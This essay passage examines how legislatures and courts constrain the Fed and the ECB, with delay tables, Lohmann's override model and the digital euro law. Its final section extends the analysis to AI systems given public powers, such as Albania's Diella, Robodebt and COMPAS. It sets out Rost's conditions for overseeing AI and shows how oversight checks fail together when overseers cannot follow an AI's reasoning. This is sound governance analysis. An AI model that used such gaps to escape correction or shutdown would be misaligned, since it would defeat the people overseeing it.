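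Congress set no limit on the Fed's purchases of mortgage bonds when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The Fed had already bought more than a trillion dollars of them, and legislators were rewriting another part of the Federal Reserve Act. This silence is better evidence of approval than most, since a senator who wanted a limit could have tried to add it to a bill that was going to pass anyway. It still falls short of consent, because a bill's sponsors may refuse an amendment that could lose them votes.

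Cheaper mortgages are popular, and that may explain the silence better than any view of the law. Few members of Congress were sympathetic to AIG, but all of them represent homeowners. If popularity is the reason, legislators will be stricter about actions that help a few unpopular firms than about actions that help many voters, regardless of which strains the mandate more. A court would not consider popularity, but an American court would probably never hear the case, because a renter who faced higher house prices could not prove the cause, just as the businesses that sued over interest rates in the 1980s could not.

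### Hundreds of bills and few laws

Members of Congress often complain about the Fed, and some introduce bills to change it. Binder and Spindel (2016), in *Independence and accountability*, collected every bill from 1947 to 2014 that dealt with the Fed's powers, structure or governance. They found 879 bills, about 13 a year, introduced by 333 members.

Hardly any passed. BloombergQuint's *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve* (2017), which draws on the same count, notes that such proposals "rarely become law". Congress revisited the Federal Reserve Act 19 times between 1913 and 2010, according to a Cato Institute book review. The two figures show that members propose changes much more often than Congress makes them, but they can't be divided to give a success rate because they cover different periods and one law can absorb many bills.

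Binder and Spindel compared the yearly number of bills about the Fed with inflation and unemployment. They found that members introduce more bills as unemployment rises, while inflation makes no clear difference. They also subtracted the number of bills that would give the Fed more power from the number that would take some away, and found that the bills lean towards restricting the Fed in bad economic years. This method counts a trivial restriction the same as a drastic one, but the pattern fits their view that members use the Fed to avoid blame for a weak economy.

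This should worry anyone who wants Congress to guard the mandate, because high unemployment is weak evidence that the Fed has exceeded its powers, and the Fed can also exceed them in a boom. Binder and Spindel also find that Congress often gives the Fed new powers after a crisis while blaming the Fed for that crisis. They suggest this is partly because a more powerful Fed is easier to blame for the next one.

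In May 2026, a House committee took up the bill to make price stability the Fed's only objective. The bill has followed the usual pattern so far, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A ban on a currency nobody was issuing

Congress's most recent limit on the Fed concerns a central bank digital currency, an electronic dollar that the public could hold as a direct claim on the Fed. The Fed had already promised to wait for Congress. In February 2025 Powell committed to a senator that there would be none while he was chair. His successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate in April 2026 that the Fed had no authority to issue one.

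Three days into his second term, President Trump forbade federal agencies to create or promote a digital dollar. Opponents still wanted a law, because a later president could revoke that order. The House passed a separate ban on 17 July 2025 by 219 votes to 210, according to *Whip Emmer's CBDC Ban Legislation Sent to Senate*, from Emmer's office, but the bill stalled. Duke University's *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026), a critical commentary by the lecturer Lee Reiners, describes its supporters' next attempts. They obtained a promise to put the ban in the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it. In April 2026 supporters attached it to a bill renewing a foreign surveillance programme, and the Senate took it out.

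The CBDC ban finally passed inside a housing bill of more than 300 pages. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Digital Dollar Freeze* (2026), the Senate approved the bill on 22 June and the House passed it the next day by 358 votes to 32. President Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last moment. *New Housing Law Bars a CBDC Through 2030* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the bill became law without his signature on 11 July. This was 359 days after the ban had barely passed the House as a standalone bill. It won a large majority the second time because few members wanted to vote against housing.

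The ban lasts until 31 December 2030. Some House Republicans had threatened to block the housing bill unless the ban was permanent and also covered research, but they got neither. Duke University also identifies a gap in the definition. The law takes its definition of "digital asset" from a 2025 statute on privately issued digital dollars, and that definition covers only assets recorded on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers share. A digital dollar on an ordinary central database, the design the ECB has considered, would apparently fall outside the ban.

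The ban on a digital dollar expires in 2030, and the question then returns to the Federal Reserve Act. Nothing in the ban requires Congress's approval after that date, so Baker McKenzie's reading that the law ensures any future digital dollar would need Congress's explicit approval seems too strong. If Warsh's reading of the Federal Reserve Act is right, the Fed already needed approval before the ban and will still need it after the ban expires.

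Defenders of Congress can point out that, for once, it set a limit before the Fed reached it. Reiners objects that the limit served banks and issuers of private digital dollars, which did not want a public competitor, and addressed a threat that did not exist, though both sides can be right. The episode also shows that the timing of a law may have little to do with the Fed. Congress passed the ban when it had a suitable bill to attach it to, and the Fed had done nothing new to provoke it.

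### Five years to a German ruling

The ECB adopted its public-sector bond programme on 4 March 2015, and the German Constitutional Court ruled against it 1,889 days later, on 5 May 2020. The German court sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice on 18 July 2017, 867 days after the programme's adoption. The EU court took 511 days to answer, and the German court took another 511 to reject the answer.

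The EU judges upheld the programme on 11 December 2018. Two days later the ECB confirmed that it would stop adding to its bonds at the end of the month, after almost four years. It started adding to them again in November 2019, after a ten-month pause. By the time of the German ruling, the pandemic had also replaced low inflation as the main emergency.

At its meeting of 3 and 4 June 2020, the ECB's Governing Council weighed the programme's benefits against its side effects, as the German court had demanded. According to the published account, members broadly agreed that the benefits had so far clearly outweighed the side effects. The ECB also allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July, 58 days after the ruling, the Bundestag voted by a large majority that the explanation was sufficient, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases under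 the programme.

The ruling did not make the ECB buy fewer bonds. At the same June meeting, the bank added €600 billion to a separate programme of pandemic purchases, bringing the total to €1.35 trillion. The ruling was a failure if the aim was to limit bond buying, but closer to a success on the court's own terms, because the judges had asked only for reasons.

Some of the complainants thought the reasons inadequate and asked the court to enforce its judgment. The court refused on 29 April 2021, finding that the government and the Bundestag had not neglected their duties when they accepted the ECB's assessment. The complainants' earlier victory therefore did not change the bond programme.

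The German judges probably contributed to one change that has lasted longer. In July 2021 the ECB published a new monetary policy strategy in which it undertook to assess the proportionality of its decisions and their possible side effects. Proportionality is a legal term that the ECB had rarely used before 2020 to explain its interest rates and bond purchases. The ECB may have adopted it partly for its own reasons, since it was reviewing its whole strategy after years of unusual measures.

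The conflict between the courts ended with neither prevailing. On 9 June 2021 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany, the usual first step towards suing a member state for breaking EU law. It closed them on 2 December, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another such ruling. Those means are limited, because the government cannot give orders to the constitutional court.

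The German judges have been more cautious since. Their next major European case concerned the EU's plan to borrow up to €750 billion for pandemic recovery, and did not involve the ECB. On 26 March 2021, the day after the Bundestag approved the plan, the court stopped the president from signing the law while it considered an injunction. It refused the injunction on 15 April and dismissed the challenges on 6 December 2022. The judges can evidently act within a day when they only have to delay a signature. They have never tried anything similar with an ECB programme that was already moving markets, where a mistake would do far more harm.

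### Restraint before anyone acts

A legislature or court may have most of its influence before it passes a law or issues a ruling. Central bankers who expect one may avoid whatever would provoke it, and the record will then contain neither the misstep nor a response.

The Fed releases transcripts of its policy meetings years later, so outsiders have an unusual chance to look for this. In *The Myth of Independence*, Binder and Spindel quote Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, at a 1996 meeting where the committee discussed aiming for 2% inflation. Greenspan warned that the target would cause trouble if it "gets out of this room". He argued that unelected officials had no right to make so basic a choice for society, and that if they tried, "our mandate would get remarkably altered".

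The Fed did not announce an inflation target until January 2012. In 2009 Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversees the Fed, advised Bernanke that a recession was the wrong time to set a target for inflation and none for jobs. By December 2010 the Fed's policy committee was hearing that politicians might now welcome an inflation target. Binder and Spindel conclude that the Fed waited for political support. Members of the policy committee also disagreed about whether a target made economic sense, so politics does not explain the whole delay.

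Paul Volcker's committee had similar worries in 1982, after very high interest rates had brought on a deep recession. Volcker told colleagues that if they got the next decision wrong, "we are going to have legislation next year without a doubt". He had deflected complaints from Congress in public, but the transcript suggests he took the threat seriously. Binder and Spindel also count more bills about the Fed in the quarter after it raises interest rates, so the threat tends to grow when the Fed is doing something unpopular.

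Expecting a response can therefore make a central bank more careful about the wrong things. Greenspan's committee feared how Congress would react to a public target, and for years the Fed discussed the subject in private. A published number would have made it easier for Congress to monitor the Fed, which is what Paul Tucker wants from a mandate. Volcker feared the reaction to high interest rates, which the law plainly allowed. In both cases the Fed feared displeasing Congress, which it could do without exceeding its powers.

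Courts could in principle produce better-targeted caution, because they punish only unlawful acts. The evidence from the ECB's later programmes is mixed. When the ECB designed its 2015 programme, with a cap and fixed country shares, it had good reason to expect a lawsuit, since the case about its 2012 promise was still before the EU judges. In the pandemic, with far more at stake, it allowed itself to depart from both safeguards. The prospect of a lawsuit seems to have influenced programme design much less in this fast crisis than in the earlier, slower one.

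### The delays side by side

The table shows the number of days from each decision to the first response that changed or settled the decision's legal position. If a case had two rulings, each ruling has its own row.

| Action | Response | Delay in days | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed lends to AIG, 16 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 673 | No more emergency loans designed for one firm |
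| The same loan | Appeals court ruling, May 2017 | More than 3,100 | Nothing |
| Fed announces mortgage-bond purchases, November 2008 | None by December 2026 | More than 6,500 so far | Nothing |
| Fed opens pandemic programmes, 17 March 2020 | CARES Act, 27 March 2020 | 10 | Up to $500 billion to support wider lending |
| CARES Act lending, 27 March 2020 | Relief act, 27 December 2020 | 275 | The main programmes could not reopen |
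| No digital dollar issued | Ban, 11 July 2026 | None: the law came first | No digital dollar on a distributed ledger until 2031 |
| ECB announces its bond-buying promise, 6 September 2012 | EU Court of Justice, 16 June 2015 | 1,013 | Upheld, with conditions |
| ECB adopts its bond programme, 4 March 2015 | EU Court of Justice, 11 December 2018 | 1,378 | Upheld |
| The same programme | German Constitutional Court, 5 May 2020 | 1,889 | The ECB had to give reasons |
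| Latvia suspends its governor, 19 February 2018 | EU Court of Justice, 26 February 2019 | 372 | Suspension annulled |
| President dismisses Lisa Cook, 25 August 2025 | Trial court order, 9 September 2025 | 15 | Cook stays while the case continues |

Congress looks faster than the courts at deciding what a central bank may do, partly because the average leaves out questions that Congress has not resolved. A court that accepts a case must eventually decide it, even if it finds that the bank did nothing wrong, but Congress can ignore a question indefinitely. The mortgage purchases, for example, have no final figure to include. Congress's quickest response also expanded what the Fed could do. Only two rows show laws that restricted something the Fed had already done.

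Courts took between two weeks and a year to deal with the dismissal of an official, and roughly three to five years to deal with bond programmes. The dismissal cases were simpler, and each began with one person who had lost a job and wanted it back. This difference supports Judge Hand's old worry about money markets more than a general complaint that courts are slow.

The table's eleven rows cannot show whether legislatures or courts are better guardians. They come from two economies that differ in many other ways, and several concern the same loan or programme. Most arose from crises, so they reveal little about how either guardian would respond if a central bank slowly expanded its role in calmer years. The table also includes only cases in which somebody objected. It would have few rows for a central bank that stayed within its mandate because it feared a response, and also for one whose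 guardian never checked what it did.

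## How hard a mandate should be to change

A legislature that can easily amend a central bank's mandate can fix an outdated rule or undo a court's mistake within months, but it can also loosen the mandate before an election. Making amendment harder restrains opportunists but also delays repairs, because the same voting rule applies whatever the reason for the change. Defenders of Congress mostly worry about mistakes that nobody can correct, while defenders of the EU treaties mainly worry that politicians will weaken the mandate under the guise of correcting it.

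### Overruling a central banker at a cost

The standard economic treatment of this trade-off, Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), starts from an older problem. Once workers and firms have agreed wages for the year, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises output, so a government is tempted to create it. Workers know this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little to stabilise output when a severe shock hits.

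In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the central banker at a cost, c, which can stand for embarrassment, lost time or a bad reaction in the markets. The government first appoints the banker and fixes c. Workers and firms then set wages based on expected inflation, e. After a shock, z, reduces output, the banker chooses the inflation rate, and the government either accepts it or incurs c to impose its own.

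A simplified version shows how this works. Let π be inflation and let output differ from its normal level by π − e − z. The government would like output to be k above normal, and it wants to minimize the loss

L = aπ² + (π − e − z − k)²

where a measures how much it dislikes inflation. The banker has the same loss function with a larger number, b, in place of a. Write p for e + z + k, the total pressure to inflate. The government's preferred inflation rate is p/(1 + a), and the banker's is p/(1 + b), which is lower. If the government accepts a rate other than its own favourite, its extra loss is (1 + a) times the square of the difference. It overrules the banker only if that extra loss is greater than c.

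Suppose a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2. When p is 2, the government wants inflation of 1 and the banker wants 0.5. The government's extra loss from accepting the banker's choice is 0.5, which is less than c, the loss from an override, so it does not override the banker. When p is 8, the government wants 4 and the banker wants 2, and the extra loss of 8 would justify an override. The banker anticipates this and chooses 3, where the extra loss is exactly 2 and an override would no longer leave the government better off. The government therefore gets much of what it wants in an emergency without having to override the banker.

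Setting c at zero makes the mandate too easy to change, because the government would always get its own way and people would expect it to. Leaving shocks aside, inflation settles where e = (e + k)/(1 + a), which gives e = k/a. With a and k both equal to 1, inflation is 1 and output is no higher than normal. If c rises to 0.02, the banker can keep inflation 0.1 below whatever the government would choose, because the government's extra loss is 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, which is no more than c. Once people expect this, inflation settles at 0.8, and the government's total loss falls from 2 to 1.64. The extra loss grows with the square of the gap between the banker's inflation and the government's choice, while expected inflation falls in proportion to the gap, so a small enough increase in c from zero always lowers the total loss.

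An infinite cost is too high if very large shocks can happen, because it rules out any override and the banker then ignores the government however bad the shock. In the example with c = 2, giving way when p is 8 adds one point of inflation and reduces the government's loss by 6. When p is 20, the banker gives way by four points and reduces the loss by 48, or 12 per point, so each point of flexibility is worth more in a bigger shock. The drawback is that people expect slightly more inflation on average, but the harm from each point of expected inflation doesn't grow with the shock. A government that starts from an infinite cost can therefore always gain by allowing an override in sufficiently extreme cases, and the best c lies between zero and infinity.

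How hard a mandate should be to change depends on how tempted the government is to create unexpected inflation. In *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, Eijffinger and Schaling (1995) studied the related question of how independent a central bank should be. They found that the best degree of independence rises with the natural rate of unemployment and with the gains from unexpected inflation.

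Some countries have roughly the kind of override rule that Lohmann describes. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances, and New Zealand's government can override its Reserve Bank. Neither the Fed nor the ECB is subject to such a rule. Lohmann also describes the override as an option to dismiss the central banker. On that reading, the notice and hearing that the Supreme Court required in Lisa Cook's case are part of c, the term for how hard an override is.

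The model makes the demanding assumption that the government can pick a banker with exactly the right preferences and then set c precisely. It also treats the government's temptation, k, as constant. Only shocks vary, so unusually high pressure always comes from a real emergency. Real governments are more tempted in some years than in others, and an amendment, unlike a single interest-rate decision, stays in force after the emergency is over.

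### Temptation and outdated limits

A simpler, illustrative example separates the two motives. In it, a legislature amends a limit whenever t + g² exceeds c, where t is its temptation to loosen the limit, g is how outdated the limit has become, and c is how hard the limit is to amend. Squaring g assumes that a badly outdated rule does disproportionate harm. In this example, t is 3.

| How outdated (g) | Pressure to amend (3 + g²) | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 25 |
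|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Amends | Does not | Does not |
| 1 | 4 | Amends | Does not | Does not |
| 2 | 7 | Amends | Amends | Does not |
| 4 | 19 | Amends | Amends | Does not |

If the difficulty of changing the mandate is set at 2, the legislature loosens a sound limit. At 25, it cannot repair even a badly outdated one. A difficulty of 5 looks best, though it still prevents the modest repair at g = 1.

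The moderate hurdle in the middle column works less well than it appears to. If t rises to 6 before an election, a hurdle of 5 no longer protects a limit that needs no repair. If t is 0 and g is 2, the pressure is only 4, so an honest legislature fails to make a repair that a tempted one would have made. The amendments that clear a moderate hurdle will therefore often update a rule and also loosen it more than the update required. Someone has to separate the update from the extra loosening, because the size of the hurdle can't.

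Even when nobody can amend a limit, a central bank facing a crisis may interpret it differently, and a court may agree. The table does not account for this possibility.

### The zone of discretion

*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) calls the politicians who delegate a power the principals and the body that receives it the agent. The agent's freedom to act, or zone of discretion, is the sum of the powers delegated to it minus the sum of the controls that the principals can use to shape or reverse its decisions. Two central banks with identical powers can have very different zones of discretion if one's legislature can undo a decision within a month and the other's can't.

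In one survey of Western Europe, constitutional courts and independent central banks have the most discretion, partly because reversing their decisions often takes a constitutional amendment. For agents with this much discretion, the survey uses the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's term "trustee", meaning an agent with broad, open-ended powers that typically governs the people who delegated to it.

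Their definition implies that a unanimity rule greatly widens the zone. Suppose three governments want a central bank to buy bonds worth €200 billion, €500 billion and €900 billion. If two of the three can overrule the bank, only €500 billion is safe, because two governments would prefer to move any other amount closer to that figure. If all three must agree, the bank can choose any amount from €200 billion to €900 billion, because any change would displease at least one government. With twenty-seven governments, the safe range under unanimity runs from the lowest amount any of them prefers to the highest.

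The same arithmetic protects the EU Court of Justice. Whether the court reads the treaties as allowing purchases of up to €300 billion or up to €800 billion, at least one government will prefer that reading to any proposed replacement. Thatcher and Stone Sweet argue that even when the court strikes down another body's decision, it is an agent whose tasks include monitoring other agents, not a principal. Judicial review can narrow the ECB's zone, but the judges decide by how much, and the governments don't regain control.

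The court has less freedom when it interprets an ordinary EU law, because Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, can correct its reading by passing a new law. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe the court in that case as more of an agent than a trustee.

Wide zones of discretion may be deliberate. Thatcher and Stone Sweet argue that politicians who want to commit themselves to a policy must give up most later controls for the commitment to be worth anything, though they also report doubts about this explanation. In the same collection, Kathleen McNamara argues that independent central banks do not always bring lower inflation, and that Western European countries adopted them in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. If politicians were copying a fashionable design, they may never have weighed the loss of control.

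### What the evidence supports

Philip Keefer and David Stasavage tested one half of the trade-off in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003) by comparing countries with more and fewer veto players, the political actors who must agree to a change in policy. Where there were several veto players, a legally independent central bank did more to hold down inflation, and politicians were less likely to replace its governor. Both effects were stronger when the veto players disagreed more. A statute promising independence gives a central bank little protection if one party can quickly repeal it.

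These findings are decent evidence that a mandate should be at least somewhat hard to change, but much weaker evidence about how hard is too hard. Keefer and Stasavage studied inflation and the turnover of central bank governors, and a country could do well on both while an outdated mandate went uncorrected for decades. Countries with many veto players also differ from others in ways that no statistical comparison can fully account for.

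Research on constitutions bears on the upper limit on how hard a mandate should be to change. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz compared the American states with about thirty countries and found that constitutions with harder amendment procedures were amended less often. He argued that a constitution that lasts a long time with few amendments must be revised some other way, usually by a court. The argument is plausible, but Lutz inferred the courts' role from the shortage of amendments and did not count judicial reinterpretations.

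Tom Ginsburg and James Melton doubt that the formal procedure matters so much. In *Does the constitutional amendment rule matter at all?* (2015), they found that the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution predicted later amendments better than the difficulty of its amendment rules did. They call a country's habit of amending its constitution an amendment culture. The EU's history fits the idea fairly well. Governments signed five major treaty revisions between 1986 and 2007 and have not attempted another general revision since, although the rule requiring unanimity stayed the same throughout.

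The ECB's role seems to have grown through interpretation. Mendes (2023) observes that it expanded while the treaty text stayed the same, which is why the political conflict ended up in court, and that the EU's political institutions accepted the bank's redefinition of its own mandate. The difficulty of amending the treaty can't be the whole cause, because the Fed also dropped its focus on the quantity of money, and bought more than a trillion dollars of mortgage bonds, under a statute that Congress could have amended at any time. But that difficulty does leave a majority that dislikes the new reading with fewer ways to reject it.

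### Is the ECB's mandate really fixed?

Critics of the EU's arrangement often describe the ECB's mandate as nearly impossible to change, which is close to true of its objectives and the ban on monetary financing. Other parts of the ECB's legal framework can be changed by easier routes, some of which governments have used.

| What changes | Who must agree | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The ECB's objectives and the ban on monetary financing | Every government and every member state's own approval procedure | No change of substance since 1992 |
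| The treaty's rules for euro countries | The same, but a simplified procedure may be enough | Article 136(3), adopted in 2011 |
| Listed articles of the ECB's Statute | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | The ECB proposed a change in 2017 and withdrew it in 2019 |
| Tasks in bank supervision | Every government, without national ratification | Conferred in 2013 |
| Rules on the use of the euro | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | The digital euro law, still under negotiation |

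The 2011 amendment came out of the debt crisis. Euro countries wanted a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and Germany worried that its Constitutional Court might find no legal basis for one. On 25 March 2011 the EU's leaders used the simplified procedure to add a paragraph to Article 136, which says that euro countries may set up such a fund and must attach strict conditions to its loans. The paragraph took effect on 1 May 2013, 768 days later, after every member state had approved it. That was slow for a financial crisis, but only about three months longer than Congress took to respond to the AIG loan.

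The governments opened the fund in October 2012, before the amendment took effect. By then the Irish member of parliament Thomas Pringle had gone to court to stop Ireland from joining it. In *Pringle v Government of Ireland*, decided on 27 November 2012, the EU Court of Justice upheld both the fund and the amendment. It classified the fund as economic policy because it aimed to keep the euro area as a whole stable, rather than to keep prices stable. Member states had kept their powers over economic policy, so they already had the power to create the fund, and the amendment only confirmed it.

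*Pringle* therefore makes the amendment a weaker counterexample. Twenty-seven countries did change the treaty during a crisis, but the change took no power from anyone, and the simplified procedure they used cannot give the EU new powers. In *Gauweiler*, the court later applied the judgment's method of classifying measures by their objectives to the ECB's bond purchases.

A less familiar way to change the ECB's powers is to amend its Statute, a protocol to the treaties with the same legal rank. Article 129(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lists articles of the Statute that Parliament and the Council can amend by ordinary legislation, including Article 18, which allows the ECB to buy and sell securities in the market. On paper, a qualified majority of governments and a majority in Parliament could therefore restrict the bond purchases that were before the courts for so long, despite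 the usual claim that this would require unanimity. Their power to do so would be limited, because the treaty would still protect the bank's independence and require it to keep prices stable.

The ECB tried this route in June 2017, when it asked for an amendment to Article 22 of the Statute that would have given it clearer powers over clearing houses, the firms that stand between the two sides of a financial trade. Parliament and the Council rewrote the proposal, and the ECB withdrew it in March 2019 because the new text no longer did what the bank wanted. Amendment was moderately difficult in this case, and the legislators refused to give the central bank the extra power on its own terms, which is more or less what defenders of legislative control would hope for.

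Bank supervision shows how much the EU can add to the ECB's role without amending the treaty. Article 127(6) lets the Council give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervising banks if every government agrees. The Commission proposed a regulation to do this in September 2012, and the Council adopted it on 15 October 2013. No national parliament had to ratify it. It is debatable whether direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks is only a set of specific tasks. *Bounded Discretion in EU Law* reports that some observers thought the ECB's new functions, including supervision, exceeded or bypassed long-standing legal limits. The German Constitutional Court accepted the arrangement in July 2019, provided the regulation is interpreted strictly.

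Taking supervision away from the ECB again would also require every government's agreement, so one satisfied country could keep it in place against the wishes of the other twenty-six. The treaty lets governments expand the bank's role in this way fairly quickly but makes the expansion very hard to reverse, which is odd if entrenchment was meant to keep that role narrow.

### The digital euro law

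The best current test of the easier routes is the law on a digital euro, the European counterpart of the digital dollar that Congress banned. The law is based on the EU's power to regulate the use of the euro, so it needs no treaty change. The Commission proposed it in June 2023, the Council adopted its position on 19 December 2025 and Parliament adopted its own on 9 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026). *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (Bonini, 2026) reports that Parliament voted to open talks over the objections of two right-wing groups.

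Legislators will decide what kind of currency the digital euro may be, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU agrees position on the digital euro* (2025) explains that the ECB will decide whether to issue it after the law passes. Parliament and the Council both want a cap on how much each person can hold, so that savers don't empty their bank accounts in a panic, but they disagree about who should set it. Parliament would leave the overall ceiling to the Commission, acting on the ECB's recommendation. Parliament and the Council could then object to the figure but not amend it. The Council wants to set the ceiling itself by a reinforced qualified majority, which would keep national governments in control.

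This is Lohmann's problem on a small scale. Nobody yet knows how much money people would move into digital euros, so the first cap may well be wrong, and the Commission could probably correct it faster than the governments could. The governments' higher hurdle would make it harder to raise the cap carelessly. Agence Europe's *MEPs set to take position on digital euro regulatory framework* quotes an anonymous critic who wanted politicians out of the decision altogether, because the cap is about financial stability and the ECB is the expert. The critic has a point about expertise, but the ECB would also issue the digital euro, and letting an issuer set its own cap is close to letting a body define its own powers, which the German judges objected to.

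EU leaders agreed on 19 March to have the digital euro law approved by the end of 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reports that an ECB official was still citing that pledge in November. The deadline now looks doubtful. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026) describes a session that ended without agreement on 19 November after more than fourteen hours. The negotiators could not settle whether the currency should be available to people under American sanctions that the EU does not recognize, such as some judges of the International Criminal Court, and they were still discussing what shops would pay.

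In the meantime, the ECB is preparing for a digital euro. It published the *Digital euro progress report* (2026) on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) describes the next step, a pilot in the second half of 2027 with central bank staff as users. The test currency will not be legal tender. The ECB hopes to be ready to issue the actual digital euro in 2029 if the law passes on time.

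European legislators have spent almost three and a half years on this law without finishing it, so ordinary legislation in the EU is not quick. But legislators can still constrain the ECB. They are writing detailed limits for the bank before it acts, and a later majority will be able to revise them. If the EU Court of Justice misreads the law, legislators can correct that too.

### Gridlock as a hidden hurdle

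In the United States, the Fed's mandate is formally easy to amend, but the Senate's sixty-vote rule and the president's veto often make it hard to amend in practice. If, in the bond example, the House majority wants purchases of $400 billion and the sixtieth senator wants $700 billion, the Fed can choose any amount in between without provoking a bill that passes. This range widens as the parties disagree more, and it may widen further from January, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president.

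Gridlock therefore gives the Fed some of the freedom that unanimity gives the ECB. Keefer and Stasavage would expect it to bring some of the same credibility, since politicians who want easier money also struggle to pass a bill. But the Fed's mandate is still easier to change, because no single senator has the veto that each EU country has. American elections can also move the range every two years. And a simple majority of senators can abolish the sixty-vote hurdle, while EU governments would have to agree unanimously to relax the unanimity rule.

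The American hurdle also falls sharply at certain moments. Congress backed the Fed's pandemic lending within ten days, when both parties saw an obvious need. This fits Lohmann's model, in which the override is available in extreme cases and rarely otherwise. But the hurdle also fell without an emergency, when supporters of a ban on a digital dollar attached it to a popular housing bill. In terms of the worked example, c had dropped while g stayed near zero.

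In the EU, how hard a rule is to change depends mostly on where its drafters happened to put it. Legislators can amend the ECB's power to trade in securities, which is in Article 18 of its Statute, by qualified majority. Changing the ban on monetary financing requires the agreement of all twenty-seven member states, even though disputes about bond purchases usually involve both rules.

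## How far an AI system with public powers resembles a central bank

No government has given an AI system anything like the authority of the Fed or the ECB, so lessons from central banks apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy depends on whether software has counterparts to the checks on a central bank, such as an inflation target and officials whom politicians can replace.

### Systems that already exist

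Albania has gone furthest, at least in name, in giving an AI system public powers. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot, and that September two presidential decrees made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for it as a "virtual minister". Rama has said that Diella will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the government promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but by August had not fully set out how it would oversee tenders. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though Diella's own development is not under suspicion.

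Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministry with no basis in the constitution or in statute. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request. They held that using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports. But according to the announcement reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), they found that they could not rule on the decrees themselves, because the decrees contained no general rule for the court to review, the members had no standing to raise a conflict between state institutions, and Diella was not an office-holder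 whose eligibility judges could check.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. The majority described Diella as a program without legal capacity, a tool for processing data in public procurement, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down. Much like Senator Melcher, the Albanian members had a constitutional complaint that no court was willing to decide. If Diella ever helps to choose between bidders, a company that loses a contract will probably have a better case.

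Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as that official's own. From 2015 the government used automation to look for overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, then truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. The claimant then had to disprove the debt.

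In 2017 a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it. In November 2019 the government gave up the method and conceded in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt calculated this way was not valid. It later promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. Parliament had written the limits, but one of the people affected had to sue to enforce them.

Courts also set the limits on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) recounts that in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use the program's scores in sentencing, but only to inform their decision and with warnings about the program's flaws. The court could not make the developer disclose its secret method.

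COMPAS only advises, as does Diella according to the Constitutional Court, so neither fully counts as an AI system with public powers. Robodebt had legal effect but only did simple arithmetic. Still, unlike the Fed's policies, Robodebt and COMPAS each affected identifiable people, who could go to court over what the program had done to them. An AI system that set interest rates would affect everybody a little, and an American who wanted to challenge it would face the same obstacles as the investor in *Raichle*.

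### Checks that fail together

Rost's paper is the most direct attempt to test whether ordinary ideas about delegated power still apply when the delegate is an AI system. It sets six conditions. The system must have legitimate authority and be accountable to someone. People must be able to correct it or shut it down. They must also have real means of contesting what it does, which Rost calls non-domination. Its powers must extend no further than the problem that justified them, and the wider system of government must be able to cope if the AI system fails. Rost treats each condition as necessary but accepts that no existing institution meets all six perfectly.

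Rost uses central banks as an example of accountability, which has three parts. A bank explains its reasoning in minutes and press conferences, its officials must justify themselves to legislators when they testify, and politicians can replace those officials through the appointments process. Strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A bank with obscure minutes may still have to face a well-briefed committee, and a governor who gives evasive answers may not be reappointed.

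All three work because the overseers can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost calls this assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal cognitive abilities. If overseers cannot follow an AI system's reasoning, neither publishing that reasoning nor giving testimony about it helps them, and they cannot tell when the system deserves to be replaced. This weakens both legitimacy and non-domination.

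Suppose that three checks each miss one breach of the mandate in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same breach only one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same analysts to follow the system, and those analysts miss one breach in ten, the three checks together will also miss one in ten, the same as a single check.

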